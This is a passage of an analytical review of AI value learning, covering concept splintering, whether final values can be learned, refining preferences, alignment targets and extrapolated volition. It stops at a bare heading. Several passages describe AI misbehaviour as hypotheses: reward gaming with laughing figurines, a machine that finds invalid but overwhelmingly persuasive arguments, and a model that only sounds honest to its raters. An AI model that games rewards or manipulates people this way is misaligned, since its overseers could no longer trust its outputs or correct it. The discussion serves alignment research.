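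Neither experiment compares how separately trained networks represent a value such as fairness, and the theory rarely addresses values either. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples, and very rarely dealing with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes working through a list of examples that starts with balls and oranges and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

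Commenters on the post doubted that even "chair" is natural. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so a mind with no interest in sitting might not group them together. Another commenter mentioned studies in which dogs sort objects more by size and texture, while people sort more by shape.

The discussion of honesty was more worrying. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home as food, but people don't call it dishonest, apparently because they don't think of ants as creatures they communicate with. The commenter who gave this example feared that a superintelligent machine might see people the same way. Another pointed out that an ambush and a false surrender both deceive the enemy, but only the false surrender abuses a signal that both sides want to keep reliable. A third argued that "honest" has approval built into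 its meaning, much as "pest" has disapproval.

If that is right, two learners could agree on everything that happened in the ambush and still have no common concept of honesty. People's verdicts may offer a way around this, because they are observations too, and two people who hear about the same false surrender will usually both call it dishonest. A machine that predicts both verdicts has to represent whatever makes them agree, so honesty might be close to a natural latent over what people say even if it isn't one over what they do. But the machine would then have learned what people would call honest, including any mistakes they all share, just as the human simulator learns what people would say about the diamond.

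### Concepts that come apart

A concept that works well in familiar cases may still split in new ones. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls the shift in concepts as the world changes "model splintering". It argues that alignment requires concept extrapolation, the ability to extend a concept or goal safely from the context that defined it to a more general one.

In his slides for *“Generalised” models*, co-author Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences are strong but underdefined. A few years later Yugoslavia had broken up and its communist government was gone, so loyalty to Croatia, to communism and to Yugoslavia now called for different actions. The man's actions in 1985 may not have shown which loyalty he would put first.

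Soares illustrates the point for machines with a well-known parable. Researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a picture of woods contained a hidden tank. It did very well on pictures they had held back from training, but it failed on new ones. They had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the classifier had learned to recognise brightness. The held-back pictures had the same flaw, so testing on them could not reveal it. Reinterpreting the labels under a better theory of physics would not have helped either, because brightness would fit the examples whatever the theory.

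*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes a plan to deal with this. The machine keeps every extension of its reward consistent with its training, and then picks a safe one. In a simple test, a classifier is trained on pictures of lions, always in the desert, and huskies, always in snow. It might learn to sort them by animal or by background. It should keep both rules and detect that they disagree about a lion in snow.

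Keeping every rule that fits the training data soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Suppose the pictures differ in three yes-or-no features, such as the animal, the background and the time of day, which always vary together in training. The machine has then seen two of the eight possible combinations. A rule can label each of the other six either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the data. With ten such features, more than 10³⁰⁷ rules fit.

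Picking a safe rule is no easier. Exactly half of the 64 rules accept any given new combination. If the rules classify outcomes as good or bad, a machine that acts only when all of them accept an outcome will never try anything new, and one that follows the majority will always face a tie. It has to start by treating some rules as more plausible than others. If it assumes that only one of ten features matters, it can identify that feature with four well-chosen questions. Without any such assumption, it would need 1,022 questions, one for each combination it hasn't seen. But that assumption fits values poorly, since people care about more than one thing.

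The machine has to identify which gaps in its examples matter, a problem Soares calls ambiguity identification. He suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or finding a simpler criterion. He also points out that a machine with a good enough model of people may already have enough information to deduce that they care more about whether a smiling figure has a brain than about the breeze nearby. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* proposes inferring some values from others, which could help in the same way, because people value happy faces for reasons that have much to do with minds and little to do with wind.

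This would make good use of what the machine knows, but it brings back the difficulty with the operator. The machine has to find her preferences in its model of her before it can use them to interpret her examples, and its concept of a preference may also have lost its clear meaning. Asking her directly works for the lion in snow, because she already has an answer. But if someone had asked the Yugoslav nationalist in 1985 which of his loyalties came first, he might have had no answer, or given one he would have rejected ten years later.

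## Can a final value be learned at all?

A Yugoslav nationalist asked about his loyalties in 1985 and again in 1995 might have given different answers. Perhaps he had found out what he valued all along, or perhaps he had come to value something else. An old philosophical argument holds that no one can learn to value something new for its own sake. If it is right, a value learner must start with at least one value that it never learned.

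### Why learning seems to need a fixed goal

In Petersen's example, someone wants money to pay for a holiday, wants the holiday in order to relax, and wants to relax in order to feel good. If asked why they want to feel good, they have little to say. Feeling good is a final value for this person, while money, the holiday and relaxation are instrumental values.

AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of chess, learned to value its queen more than its knights by playing against itself for a few hours. But it values the queen only because having one usually helps it win, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. Winning is its final value, and playing more games will not change that.

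Petersen argues that any learner must have a goal it did not learn. If a cosmic ray or a blow to the head improved someone's thinking, we wouldn't say that the person had learned anything, because learning is a response to feedback, and feedback compares how things are with how they should be. If a system replaces a goal because it was turning out badly, it must have judged that goal by some further standard, so it was pursuing the goal as a means of meeting the standard. If it learned the standard too, it must have judged that by another. The series has to end with a goal the system did not learn.

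The argument goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends, and to David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot provide a motive. Bostrom applies it to reinforcement learning, where the reward function stays fixed and the learner only gets better at estimating which actions and situations lead to reward.

The argument concerns only what a system can learn by its own standards. Developers can still train a new final value into a system by altering it until it meets their standards, much as natural selection gave people their final values. But if the training goes wrong, the system has no reason of its own to correct the result.

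### Values in a sealed envelope

Bostrom accepts that his value learner has an unchanging final goal. In a passage that Petersen quotes, he writes that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". Suppose the machine that must realise the values in his envelope starts out 70% confident that he wrote about happiness and 30% confident that he wrote about knowledge. It then reads his books and reverses those probabilities. The machine will now act very differently, but its final goal is still to realise the values in the envelope.

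Petersen is willing to call this learning a final value, provided the goal is obscure to the agent at first. AlphaZero's goal doesn't qualify, because the program can always determine whether it has won.

This explains how a machine with a fixed goal could come to act on values that nobody programmed into it. But anyone who could fill the envelope with an adequate description of human values could give that description to the machine and would not need a value learner. A useful value criterion therefore has to pick out values that nobody has written down. Petersen suggests "do what humans would find most rewarding". *Superintelligence 21* lists two others from Bostrom's book: what a particular simulated person would report as his values if he had enormous computing power, and whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values, which Bostrom calls the Hail Mary approach. Bostrom (2014) explains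 in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* that the best candidates may be very difficult to implement, so easier but less ideal ones are worth considering.

The choice of criterion matters because the same evidence can lead to different conclusions under different criteria. Suppose a machine discovers that people find a certain drug more rewarding than anything else. It will conclude that they should have the drug if its criterion is what people find most rewarding, but it may conclude the opposite if its criterion is what the simulated person would report. A machine with the first criterion would not switch to the second however much more evidence it saw, because it judges every possible set of values by the criterion it already has.

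Bostrom's answer therefore shifts the problem to choosing the criterion. This is still progress because a short criterion might pick out values far too complex to write down. But the machine has no way to learn that its criterion is wrong, so the designers have to get it right before they switch the machine on.

### Filling in a vague goal

Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seems to learn a final value. Petersen says we could describe him as replacing the final goal of hoarding wealth with that of spreading good cheer. We could also say that he always wanted to be happy and changed his mind about what happiness involved. The second description fits specificationism, the view that people can reason about final ends by making vague ones more precise.

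If an agent's beliefs can reshape its final goal while that goal directs its actions, the agent needs a way to settle which should change when the two conflict. Someone who wants grapes that seem out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting them. Petersen thinks the choice depends on which change causes the least conflict with the person's other beliefs and desires. He compares this search for coherence to seating wedding guests, where no guest's place is fixed in advance and the aim is the arrangement with the most goodwill and the least friction overall.

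Petersen concedes that maximal coherence would then be the agent's true final goal, which it could not learn. So he too answers the old argument by keeping one goal fixed. Coherence alone is also a poor guide, since a machine devoted to making paperclips could be perfectly coherent. A machine seeking coherence could even steer its learning towards goals that are easy to achieve, which he calls "thinkful wishing".

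### Blending a value out of simpler ones

Petersen proposes supplying the missing content by giving the machine many simple final values that together point to a complex one. He calls such agents miktotelic, from the Greek for "blended goals". The idea comes from a dispute among philosophers over whether a frog that snaps at a small dark moving patch takes it for a fly, for food or just for a dark spot. If the frog snapped only when the thing was also warm, smelled right and buzzed, "fly" would be a better description of what it was after. A machine rewarded for smiles alone might fill the world with smiling figurines, so Petersen would also reward it for laughter, contented sighs, people's reports that they are happy, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion. To balance all these, the machine might have to work out that happiness underlies most of them.

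He illustrates the blending with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had an offer from Harvard. When the philosopher Ernest Nagel told him to apply his own theories, Raiffa is said to have replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact he and his wife did score the two universities on ten objectives. They then lived for a week as if they had decided, to see how well they slept. Petersen invents scores for three objectives:

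| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Weighted 5, 3, 2 | Weighted 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard scores higher on two of the three objectives and wins under the first set of weights, while Columbia has the higher simple total and wins under the second. Petersen argues that people agonise over such choices because they think one answer really is better, which suggests a further value, such as happiness, behind the separate objectives. But the Raiffas could equally have agonised because they didn't know what life at Harvard would be like.

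A machine would need more than a set of weights. Petersen imagines rules that, for example, penalize the machine steeply whenever one kind of reward stays too low for too long. He calls finding the right mixture the recipe problem. Cooks can reverse-engineer a dish by trial and error, but he thinks we would probably get no second try after our first error with a superintelligence.

The claim that the blend is learnable also has a problem. Petersen says the best way to satisfy all the rules would be so hard to calculate that the machine would have to treat its own goal as a mystery. But good chess moves are hard to calculate too, and AlphaZero's goal is still just to win. If the designers fix the rewards and the rules for combining them, the machine's final goal is to score well by those rules. It will investigate happiness only if doing so helps it score well. Using many signals makes cheating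 harder, but a powerful enough machine might build figurines that laugh, sigh and produce the right scans. Petersen acknowledges this kind of risk. Evolution gave people separate rewards for eating, sex and caring for their young, and the blend led them towards happiness at least as much as towards reproduction.

### Making a value more precise

London and Mohseni give a mathematical account of how an agent can make its values more precise. They build on a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, in which acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions, such as "I spend a week by the sea". An agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, and its preferences over propositions satisfy four axioms:

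- Ordering: the agent can rank any two propositions, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- Averaging: if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse.
- Impartiality: the agent can test whether two equally good propositions are equally probable by combining each with a third, and the result doesn't depend on which suitable third proposition it uses.
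- Continuity: the ranking doesn't jump when a proposition changes gradually.

Bolker proved that we can describe such an agent by probabilities and utilities. The utility of "A or B" is the average of the utilities of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. Rating acts this way follows evidential decision theory, which is disputed, but the basic result about refinement depends on little more than the averaging.

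Suppose a woman can spend a week by the sea, which she values at 10, or stay at home, which she values at 8. She then refines the first act by distinguishing a week at a resort from a week in a fishing village. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give the two versions once she has thought about them, and let q be the probability that a week by the sea would have turned out to be the first. London and Mohseni's reflection condition is the assumption that her present value for the act, U₀(A), equals the value she expects, on average, to give it later:

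U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

If she already expected to think better of the sea, she should value it more now.

Suppose q is one half, and she thinks one version will turn out to be worth 14 and the other 6, but doesn't know which. The average is 10, as the condition requires. After refining the act, she can choose the version worth 14, so she expects to gain 4. If she instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the versions differ in this way and a 50% chance that both are worth 10, she expects to gain 2.

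The expected gain from refining her favoured act can never be negative, because the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them. The gain is positive if the versions might differ in value and each has some probability of being the one she would have ended up with. It can also be positive when she is sure the versions are equally good. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that both are worth 14 and that both are worth 6. She will go to the sea in the first case and stay at home, which is worth 8, in the second, for an average of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 8 = 11. That is 1 more than the 10 she would expect from going to the sea without refining the act.

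### The arborist and the baker

In London and Mohseni's main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they think only about shares, so more for one means less for the other, and an equal split gives each 1/2. They then talk and discover that the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, while the baker wants the rind for pastries. If each cares about nothing else, the arborist can take all the seeds and the baker all the rind, and each gets 1.

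The reflection condition holds here because half the seeds and half the rind together are still worth 1/2 to each of them. Any gain comes from dividing the two parts separately and depends on how much their preferences differ. If the arborist gives the seeds 80% of the weight and the baker gives the rind 80%, each can get 0.8, but if they weigh the two parts alike, refining gains them nothing.

London and Mohseni generalise this to parties who use Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. They claim that if the parties' weights might differ, both should expect to do strictly better after refining. The proof assumes that neither party can lose under Nash's solution when more deals become possible, which is not true in general.

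Suppose that half the seeds are almost as good as all of them to either person, while the rind's value is proportional to how much of it they have. Before refining, both give the seeds and the rind equal weight, so half the orange is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to each. Afterwards they share the seeds and bargain over the rind. Suppose the arborist and the baker are equally likely to discover that their weights for the rind are 0.4 and 0.3 respectively, or 0.6 and 0.7. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both, Nash's solution gives the baker about 0.725 in the first case and 0.733 in the second. She therefore expects about 0.73, less than the 0.75 she would have had without refining, while the arborist expects about 0.80. Whenever their weights differ, there is some deal that both would prefer to equal halves, but Nash's solution need not be such a deal.

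The result is more limited for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. London and Mohseni argue that if one player refines an act, the expected total payoff rises above zero, at least if the players settle on the equilibrium with the highest total. When both players prefer the same version of the act, that version replaces the one they both like less. The result does not cover games such as chess, whose rules keep the payoffs opposed. It also concerns only the total, so one player may still lose.

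The proof also needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states. The theorem requires only that the changes to the two players' payoffs are not perfectly opposed, but the proof assumes they are not negatively correlated at all. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match. Suppose the player who wants a match discovers two ways to show heads. One gives her 0.1 more and her opponent 1 less, and the other does the reverse. She will use only the first, and their average total payoff will fall from 0 to −0.45. These changes are perfectly opposed, but adding a little random noise would satisfy the theorem's stated condition and leave the total well below zero.

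### Refining values, learning facts and changing one's mind

London and Mohseni say that refining values can't be reduced to learning facts. They claim that refinement still brings benefits in games, where new information can make a player worse off because opponents respond to it. This is a weak basis for the distinction, because refinement can also leave players worse off, as the examples of the baker and the matching-pennies players show.

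What the agent can choose is a better basis, but having more options can increase her expected gain without changing her values. Suppose the woman learns whether the weather by the sea will make her week worth 14 or 6, which are equally likely. She expects to gain 1, because she can stay at home if it will rain. When the resort and the village are worth 14 and 6, she expects to gain 4, because she can choose the village but not the weather. Similarly, the arborist presumably wanted to grow trees before she found the orange, and she discovered that she could have the seeds without the rind.

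The model has a fixed standard as well. London and Mohseni compare their agent with an unbounded one that has already considered every refinement and has a complete utility function. Their agent starts with only the part of that function covering the distinctions it has made so far. In this respect it resembles Bostrom's machine with the envelope, except that the envelope contains the agent's own complete values.

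The reflection condition doesn't guarantee that a later valuation is a better one. Suppose a pill would randomly change the woman's taste for the sea, leaving her equally likely to value the week at 14 or at 6. The average is still 10, so the condition holds. After taking the pill, she would go to the sea if she valued it at 14, and otherwise stay at home, which is worth 8. By her later values, she expects 11 on average, a gain of 1. By her present values, the sea is worth 10 and home 8, so she expects 9, a loss of 1. The formula treats this change of taste like a discovery about what the sea was worth to her all along.

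London and Mohseni exclude such cases by stipulation. They say they are modelling a more precise specification of commitments the agent already endorses, not experiences that transform its preferences. A change the agent can foresee and does not endorse would also break the reflection condition. If someone had warned Scrooge that three ghosts would make him love giving money away, the warning would not have made him value giving any more that evening, so he could not have used the theorem to decide whether to let them in. The ghosts helped him learn what he valued if he had wanted happiness all along, but if his final goal was hoarding, they replaced it, and by his own standards at the time he should have kept them out.

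## Which questions about values would a perfect learning method leave open?

Bostrom's value learner would carry out whatever he had written in the envelope, but he would still have to decide what to write. Petersen considers this the hardest philosophical problem in value learning. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, similarly divide alignment into the technical problem of making a machine act on the intended values and the normative problem of deciding which values to intend. They report that researchers have given the normative problem relatively little attention.

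Even with a perfect learning method, somebody would still have to tell a robot which of the things it had learned to act on. Suppose a care robot looks after a man of 85 who wants to climb a ladder and clear his gutters. The robot has learned exactly what he wants, what he would want after thinking about it for a week, what his society expects of a carer, and how each course of action would affect his life.

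### What should the machine learn?

| Target | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| His present preference | Holds the ladder |
| His considered judgement | Calls a roofer, which he would choose after thinking about broken hips |
| The norms of good care | Warns him, then lets him decide |
| His welfare | Locks the ladder away |

The robot may be right about the man in all four rows, so watching him for longer would not favour one row over another.

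Most designers choose preferences as the target, often without discussing the alternatives. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this choice to economics, where theorists infer people's preferences from their choices. Of the 94 alignment papers it reviews, most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. Convenience is part of the reason. Dale and Saad point out that social scientists already know how to measure preferences and that machine learning can extract them from data, whereas many moral concepts are hard to measure. They add that a target that is easy to work with can still be the wrong one.

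*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest critique of preference-based alignment. Its first point is that a preference, in the theory of rational choice, is only an ordering of two options, without the reasons behind it. A machine that generalises from a few choices without knowing those reasons can go wrong, as it might with Miriam's vaccination. A perfect learner would avoid this problem because it would know what people prefer in every case.

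Other parts of the critique apply even to a perfect learner. Some preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. A utility function can represent this only as a tie, which any small bonus would break. If both options score 50 and $100 is worth 0.1, then moving with an extra $100 scores 50.1, and she should move. A real person would probably be as torn as before. A machine that maximised such a function would settle a question that she had left open.

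Preferences also change, sometimes for reasons that give the later ones no more authority than the earlier ones. People who have few options may learn to want little. Someone may drift into new tastes or deliberately take up a new way of life. The robot could know what the man wanted at 60, what he wants now, and what he will want after a year of its company, and still have no reason to favour any of the three. If it satisfied whatever he wants at the moment, it would again have an incentive to make people easier to please. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes their wants until they comply.

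Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning each machine with the norms of its social role. For a general assistant, those norms would come from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what people want, leaves hard choices to them, lets their values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others.

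They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare a model's answers and the developers train it towards the answers those people prefer. Those people usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their preferences are evidence about a standard and may not match what they would most enjoy. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, considered all three qualities, but the training reduced their feedback to a single reward.

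A preference theorist can accept much of this and reply that the target should be informed preferences, or what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. That handles the man who has forgotten how brittle his bones are, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it does not handle changes in preferences that have nothing to do with information.

In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) defends current practice more directly. Developers compare particular answers, reduce particular harms and revise as they go, without first describing a perfectly just outcome. In a version published in 2026, Pattison calls the lack of fixed principles a strength rather than the defect critics see, because people who disagree about the ideal can still agree that one answer is worse than another. He also doubts that reformers need to describe the ideal before they can measure progress.

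This is persuasive for systems that people can inspect and retrain, but it requires someone to notice the harm and be able to undo it, and some shared idea of what counts as harm. The role-based proposal also has a gap, because nobody has experience with an assistant far more capable than the person it serves. Societies worked out what to expect of nurses and secretaries over generations, with people of ordinary ability in those jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to set the standard for such an assistant.

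### Whose values count?

The man has a daughter, who will worry if he climbs. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to tell the robot how to take both people into account. Suppose the robot and everyone affected satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the robot prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

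U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. If climbing is worth 4 to the father and −6 to the daughter, equal weights give −2 and the robot refuses. If the father's wishes count double because it is his house, the total is 2 and the robot holds the ladder. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone who might turn out to be anybody should assign equal probability to being each person. Even with equal weights, somebody must put the two people's utilities on a common scale. A machine has the same problem when it averages candidate utility functions.

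Developers often combine people's preferences without choosing a principle for doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that training on many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which uses only the order in which people rank the options. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators slightly prefer an answer containing a demeaning joke, by 1 unit each, and the other 40 dislike it by 10 units each. That answer wins by 60 votes to 40, although its total score is 60 − 400 = −340. Giving extra weight to the people the joke demeans would reverse the result. So would a rule that gives all the weight to the strongest objection, but that rule would also let one easily offended person veto almost anything.

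*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects aggregated preferences as a target for alignment. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences frequently drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse, and proposes aligning machines with people's aspirations instead. People also disagree about aspirations, so the proposal leaves open whose to use.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of machine to negotiate the norms it must follow, as drivers follow the rules of the road without agreeing on where to go. This would replace the search for a single scale of value. They credit the philosopher Iason Gabriel with a similar argument, published in 2020. On this view, designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of trying to establish which principles are true, because a developer who claimed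 to know the true ones would be imposing them on everyone who disagreed.

This has practical advantages. A company with its own interests might accept a rule that also binds its rivals, whereas those with a realistic chance of building a machine that impartially served humanity would have little incentive to build it. But the approach does not entirely avoid preferences. In one example, most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto. They justify the veto either by mutual respect or as a policy everyone would prefer on reflection, and a preference theorist could accept the second justification without giving up their own theory.

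A harder problem is deciding who takes part. Soares asks whether children, animals, and future and past people count. None of them can negotiate with a technology company, and most lack the influence that ordinary bargainers get from being able to withdraw their cooperation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow machines to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. The hypothetical agreement could include those who cannot negotiate, if somebody first decides that they belong in it and how much they could demand. Fairness then depends on a moral judgement about who has standing, which the search for fair principles was supposed to avoid.

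### What would people want if they had thought longer?

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a machine should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The machine would act where those wishes agree. Bostrom uses the name indirect normativity for this and similar proposals, in which designers specify a way of finding the right values and the machine carries it out. In one version, the machine would predict what an operator would decide if she knew everything it knows, or had considered many moral arguments. In another, it would aim to do whatever the true moral theory requires, without relying on her judgment.

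Such proposals are attractive because present values are probably mistaken in places. A participant in *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an online discussion, observes that the modern world is better because the ancient Romans failed to lock in their values, and sees no reason to think moral progress stopped in 2022. The discussion also includes the claim that human values would not all converge on a single point, even after reflection. If that is right, people may agree on too few wishes to guide a machine through most of its decisions.

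A single person's reflection may not lead to one conclusion either. Suppose the man would decide to give up ladders if he talked first to a surgeon and then to his brother, who still climbs at 90, but would decide to carry on if he talked to them in the opposite order. The robot can predict both decisions perfectly, but "what he would want after reflection" could refer to either one until somebody specifies the order.

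The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a deeper objection in 1995, against theories that define a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would advise. To compare all the lives the person could lead, the adviser would have to know what living each one is like. But living a life changes what a person notices and cares about, so someone formed by one life may be unable to appreciate another. A contented nun and a contented gambler, for example, may each be unable to see what the other enjoys. Perhaps no one could appreciate both lives from a single point of view, and an adviser who could might have so little in common with the original person that the advice would carry no special authority.

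Giving someone only partial information avoids much of this problem. The man can learn the odds of a broken hip and remain himself. Extrapolation is most convincing when it changes a person so little that she would recognise the better-informed judgement as her own, and least convincing for changes as large as those Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind.

### When approval stops being a test

Soares explains why showing people the arguments behind an extrapolation could fail as a way to check it. Simulating an operator's years of reflection would take a lot of computing power, and might be immoral, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be sentient. A machine could instead search for the moral arguments that would bring her to a stable view she approved of afterwards, but the most effective arguments might cause a psychotic breakdown or a religious conversion.

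In everyday life, an argument that convinces clever and sceptical people is often valid, but this can stop being true when a powerful search selects the argument. Suppose the best valid argument on some question would convince 90% of careful readers, and one candidate argument in a million is invalid but would convince 99%. A philosopher who thinks of 100 arguments has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one of these invalid arguments. A machine that examines 100 million will find about 100 of them, and if it presents the most convincing argument it has found, that argument will be invalid, even though the readers are just as careful.

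Asking people to label arguments as valid or invalid does not solve the problem, because they have to read the arguments first. They will label an invalid but overwhelmingly persuasive argument as valid, and the machine will learn from the mistake. Soares sees the same problem with asking a superintelligent machine to write a paper that makes readers feel it has resolved the question of consciousness. Readers' feeling that they understand would no longer be good evidence that they do.

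A design could limit the search, for instance by having the machine supply facts while people come up with their own arguments. This would keep approval closer to its ordinary meaning. But a machine can still persuade people by choosing which facts to supply, and people would lose some of the help with moral questions that made extrapolation attractive.

### An argument against human values

Evolutionary debunking arguments show how much could depend on this. Dale and Saad introduce them with the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that he once swallowed a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief might still happen to be true, but he has lost his justification for it. In a debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped people's values but favoured reproduction over moral truth, so, the argument goes,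 those values are unjustified.

Some versions of these arguments attack only particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution, or the greater weight people give to their own species. Philosophers dispute all of the arguments. Dale and Saad take no side and use them to test alignment schemes. A scheme that cannot handle them is incomplete, and a machine that drops its values in response to one may also drop them for other reasons.

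A machine aligned with people's actual preferences would ignore the argument about species for as long as most people did, and if the argument is sound, it would keep enforcing a prejudice. A machine aligned with the true moral theory might accept the argument and abandon a value that nearly everyone holds, which would be a disaster if the argument is unsound. A machine aligned with what people would want on reflection would have to predict whether they would accept the argument, and whether they would do so for good reasons.

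An argument can change a machine's decision without being sound. Suppose the machine that manages a town's land is considering a housing project worth 10 units to the residents. On the view that animals count equally, the project also does 30 units of harm to wildlife, and on the view that only people count, it does none. If the machine gives the first view a probability of 0.2, the project is worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4. If a debunking argument raises that probability to 0.4, the project is worth −2 and the machine cancels it. It does so even though nobody has refuted the residents' view that only people count, and it still gives that view a probability of 0.6.

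According to the most ambitious version of the argument, evolution has left all human values deeply and irreparably mistaken. An engineer who believed this could not solve the problem by telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because evolution also produced her judgement that a machine ought to do so. Dale and Saad consider such global arguments the least plausible, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

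Some philosophers avoid the threat by denying that moral facts are independent of people's attitudes. Our attitudes settle what etiquette requires, so we don't worry that history has distorted our knowledge of it. If morality works the same way, evolution helped create the moral facts rather than hiding them. This may be right, but it protects a machine only if the machine accepts it. Dale and Saad point out that a machine could change its values in response to a debunking argument whether or not the argument's assumptions are correct. They favour a parliamentary approach, which in general means giving rival moral views a share of influence so that no single argument can determine the machine's values. This would make sudden reversals less likely, though the designers would still have to decide which views to include.

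### How little can designers assume?

In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) advises designers to assume as little as possible about the nature of morality, because trusting a scheme that fails could be catastrophic, while rejecting one that would have worked only loses some time. Each extra assumption raises the risk of trusting a scheme that fails. If assumptions are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, four have about a 66% chance of all being true, and five have about a 59% chance.

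Worley applies this to the existence of moral facts. If designers wrongly assume that such facts exist and that the machine can find them, it may wait forever for guidance or mistake arbitrary claims for facts. If they wrongly assume that there are no moral facts, the machine may still do fairly well, because the facts would presumably have influenced the human values it learns. Worley prefers that the machine assume neither and be able to revise its position. Designers then have to choose norms for settling conflicts without claiming that the norms are true.

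The advice is sensible, but the second step depends on moral facts having shaped human values, which debunking arguments deny. A machine that is open to revising its moral views is also more exposed to such arguments. And caution does not always favour the smaller assumption. Worley recommends assuming that a machine would have a mind, even though this is the riskier assumption, because he doubts that methods without it can succeed.

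van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the failures that would remain. They write about robots that keep learning after their makers have released them, and argue that full alignment is impossible. No authority can represent every view, any list of values will be too narrow or contain conflicts, values change, and engineers may be unable to encode them in all their complexity. Designers should therefore ask what misalignment people can accept. A playground is the model. Children will fall, so the builders limit the height and put something soft underneath. The remaining risk should be limited and justified, and people should be able to revise their assessment of it.

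The first two reasons show that no machine will satisfy everyone, but not the stronger claim that no machine can fully share a chosen set of values. The practical advice is still sound without that claim. It suits the care robot well, since a wrong decision about the gutters harms few people and its makers can learn from it. It is poorly suited to a machine that controls the whole future, because there might be nobody left who could revise the assessment. Someone also has to decide which risks are justified, and to whom.

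### Can the philosophy wait?

One response is to postpone the moral questions. Engineers could first build machines that carry out limited tasks and accept correction. People could then spend decades on the questions, perhaps with the machines' help. Soares allows that a machine that merely does what its operators mean might be enough for concrete goals. The Roman example also supports delay, since a generation that settled these questions in a hurry might lock in its own mistakes.

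The case for waiting is good for machines as limited as the software that books dental appointments, but developers are already automating moral judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention systems that block offensive posts and training that makes language models less harmful, both of which depend on a view about what counts as harm. Waiting also leaves someone in charge until the decision is made. Soares expects very small groups to control the first superintelligent systems, and calls this a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions. A plan to decide later has to specify who will decide and what will stop the people who control the machines from deciding sooner.

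The people who decide later must also still be able to judge for themselves. Soares notes that a machine cannot entirely avoid influencing its operators, because even asking about their values affects them. Designers who want to postpone the other philosophical questions therefore need to settle early which ways of changing someone's values are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to distinguish these from illegitimate ones.

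## How much of the problem remains once a machine understands human values?

People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because sex leads to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. Soares concludes from this that a machine could likewise understand what its makers intended without adopting it as a goal.

The analogy may be too pessimistic in one respect. Our distant ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness, so natural selection couldn't favor those who pursued it, and favored hunger, lust and affection instead. A language model has already learned a good deal about honesty and kindness from human writing when its developers start rewarding some of its answers over others, so they can try to reward it for acting on concepts it already has. But the rewards depend on what the model does, so a model that tries to be honest and one that tries to sound honest to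 its raters could earn the same rewards in training, and both might understand honesty equally well.

### Barnett's argument

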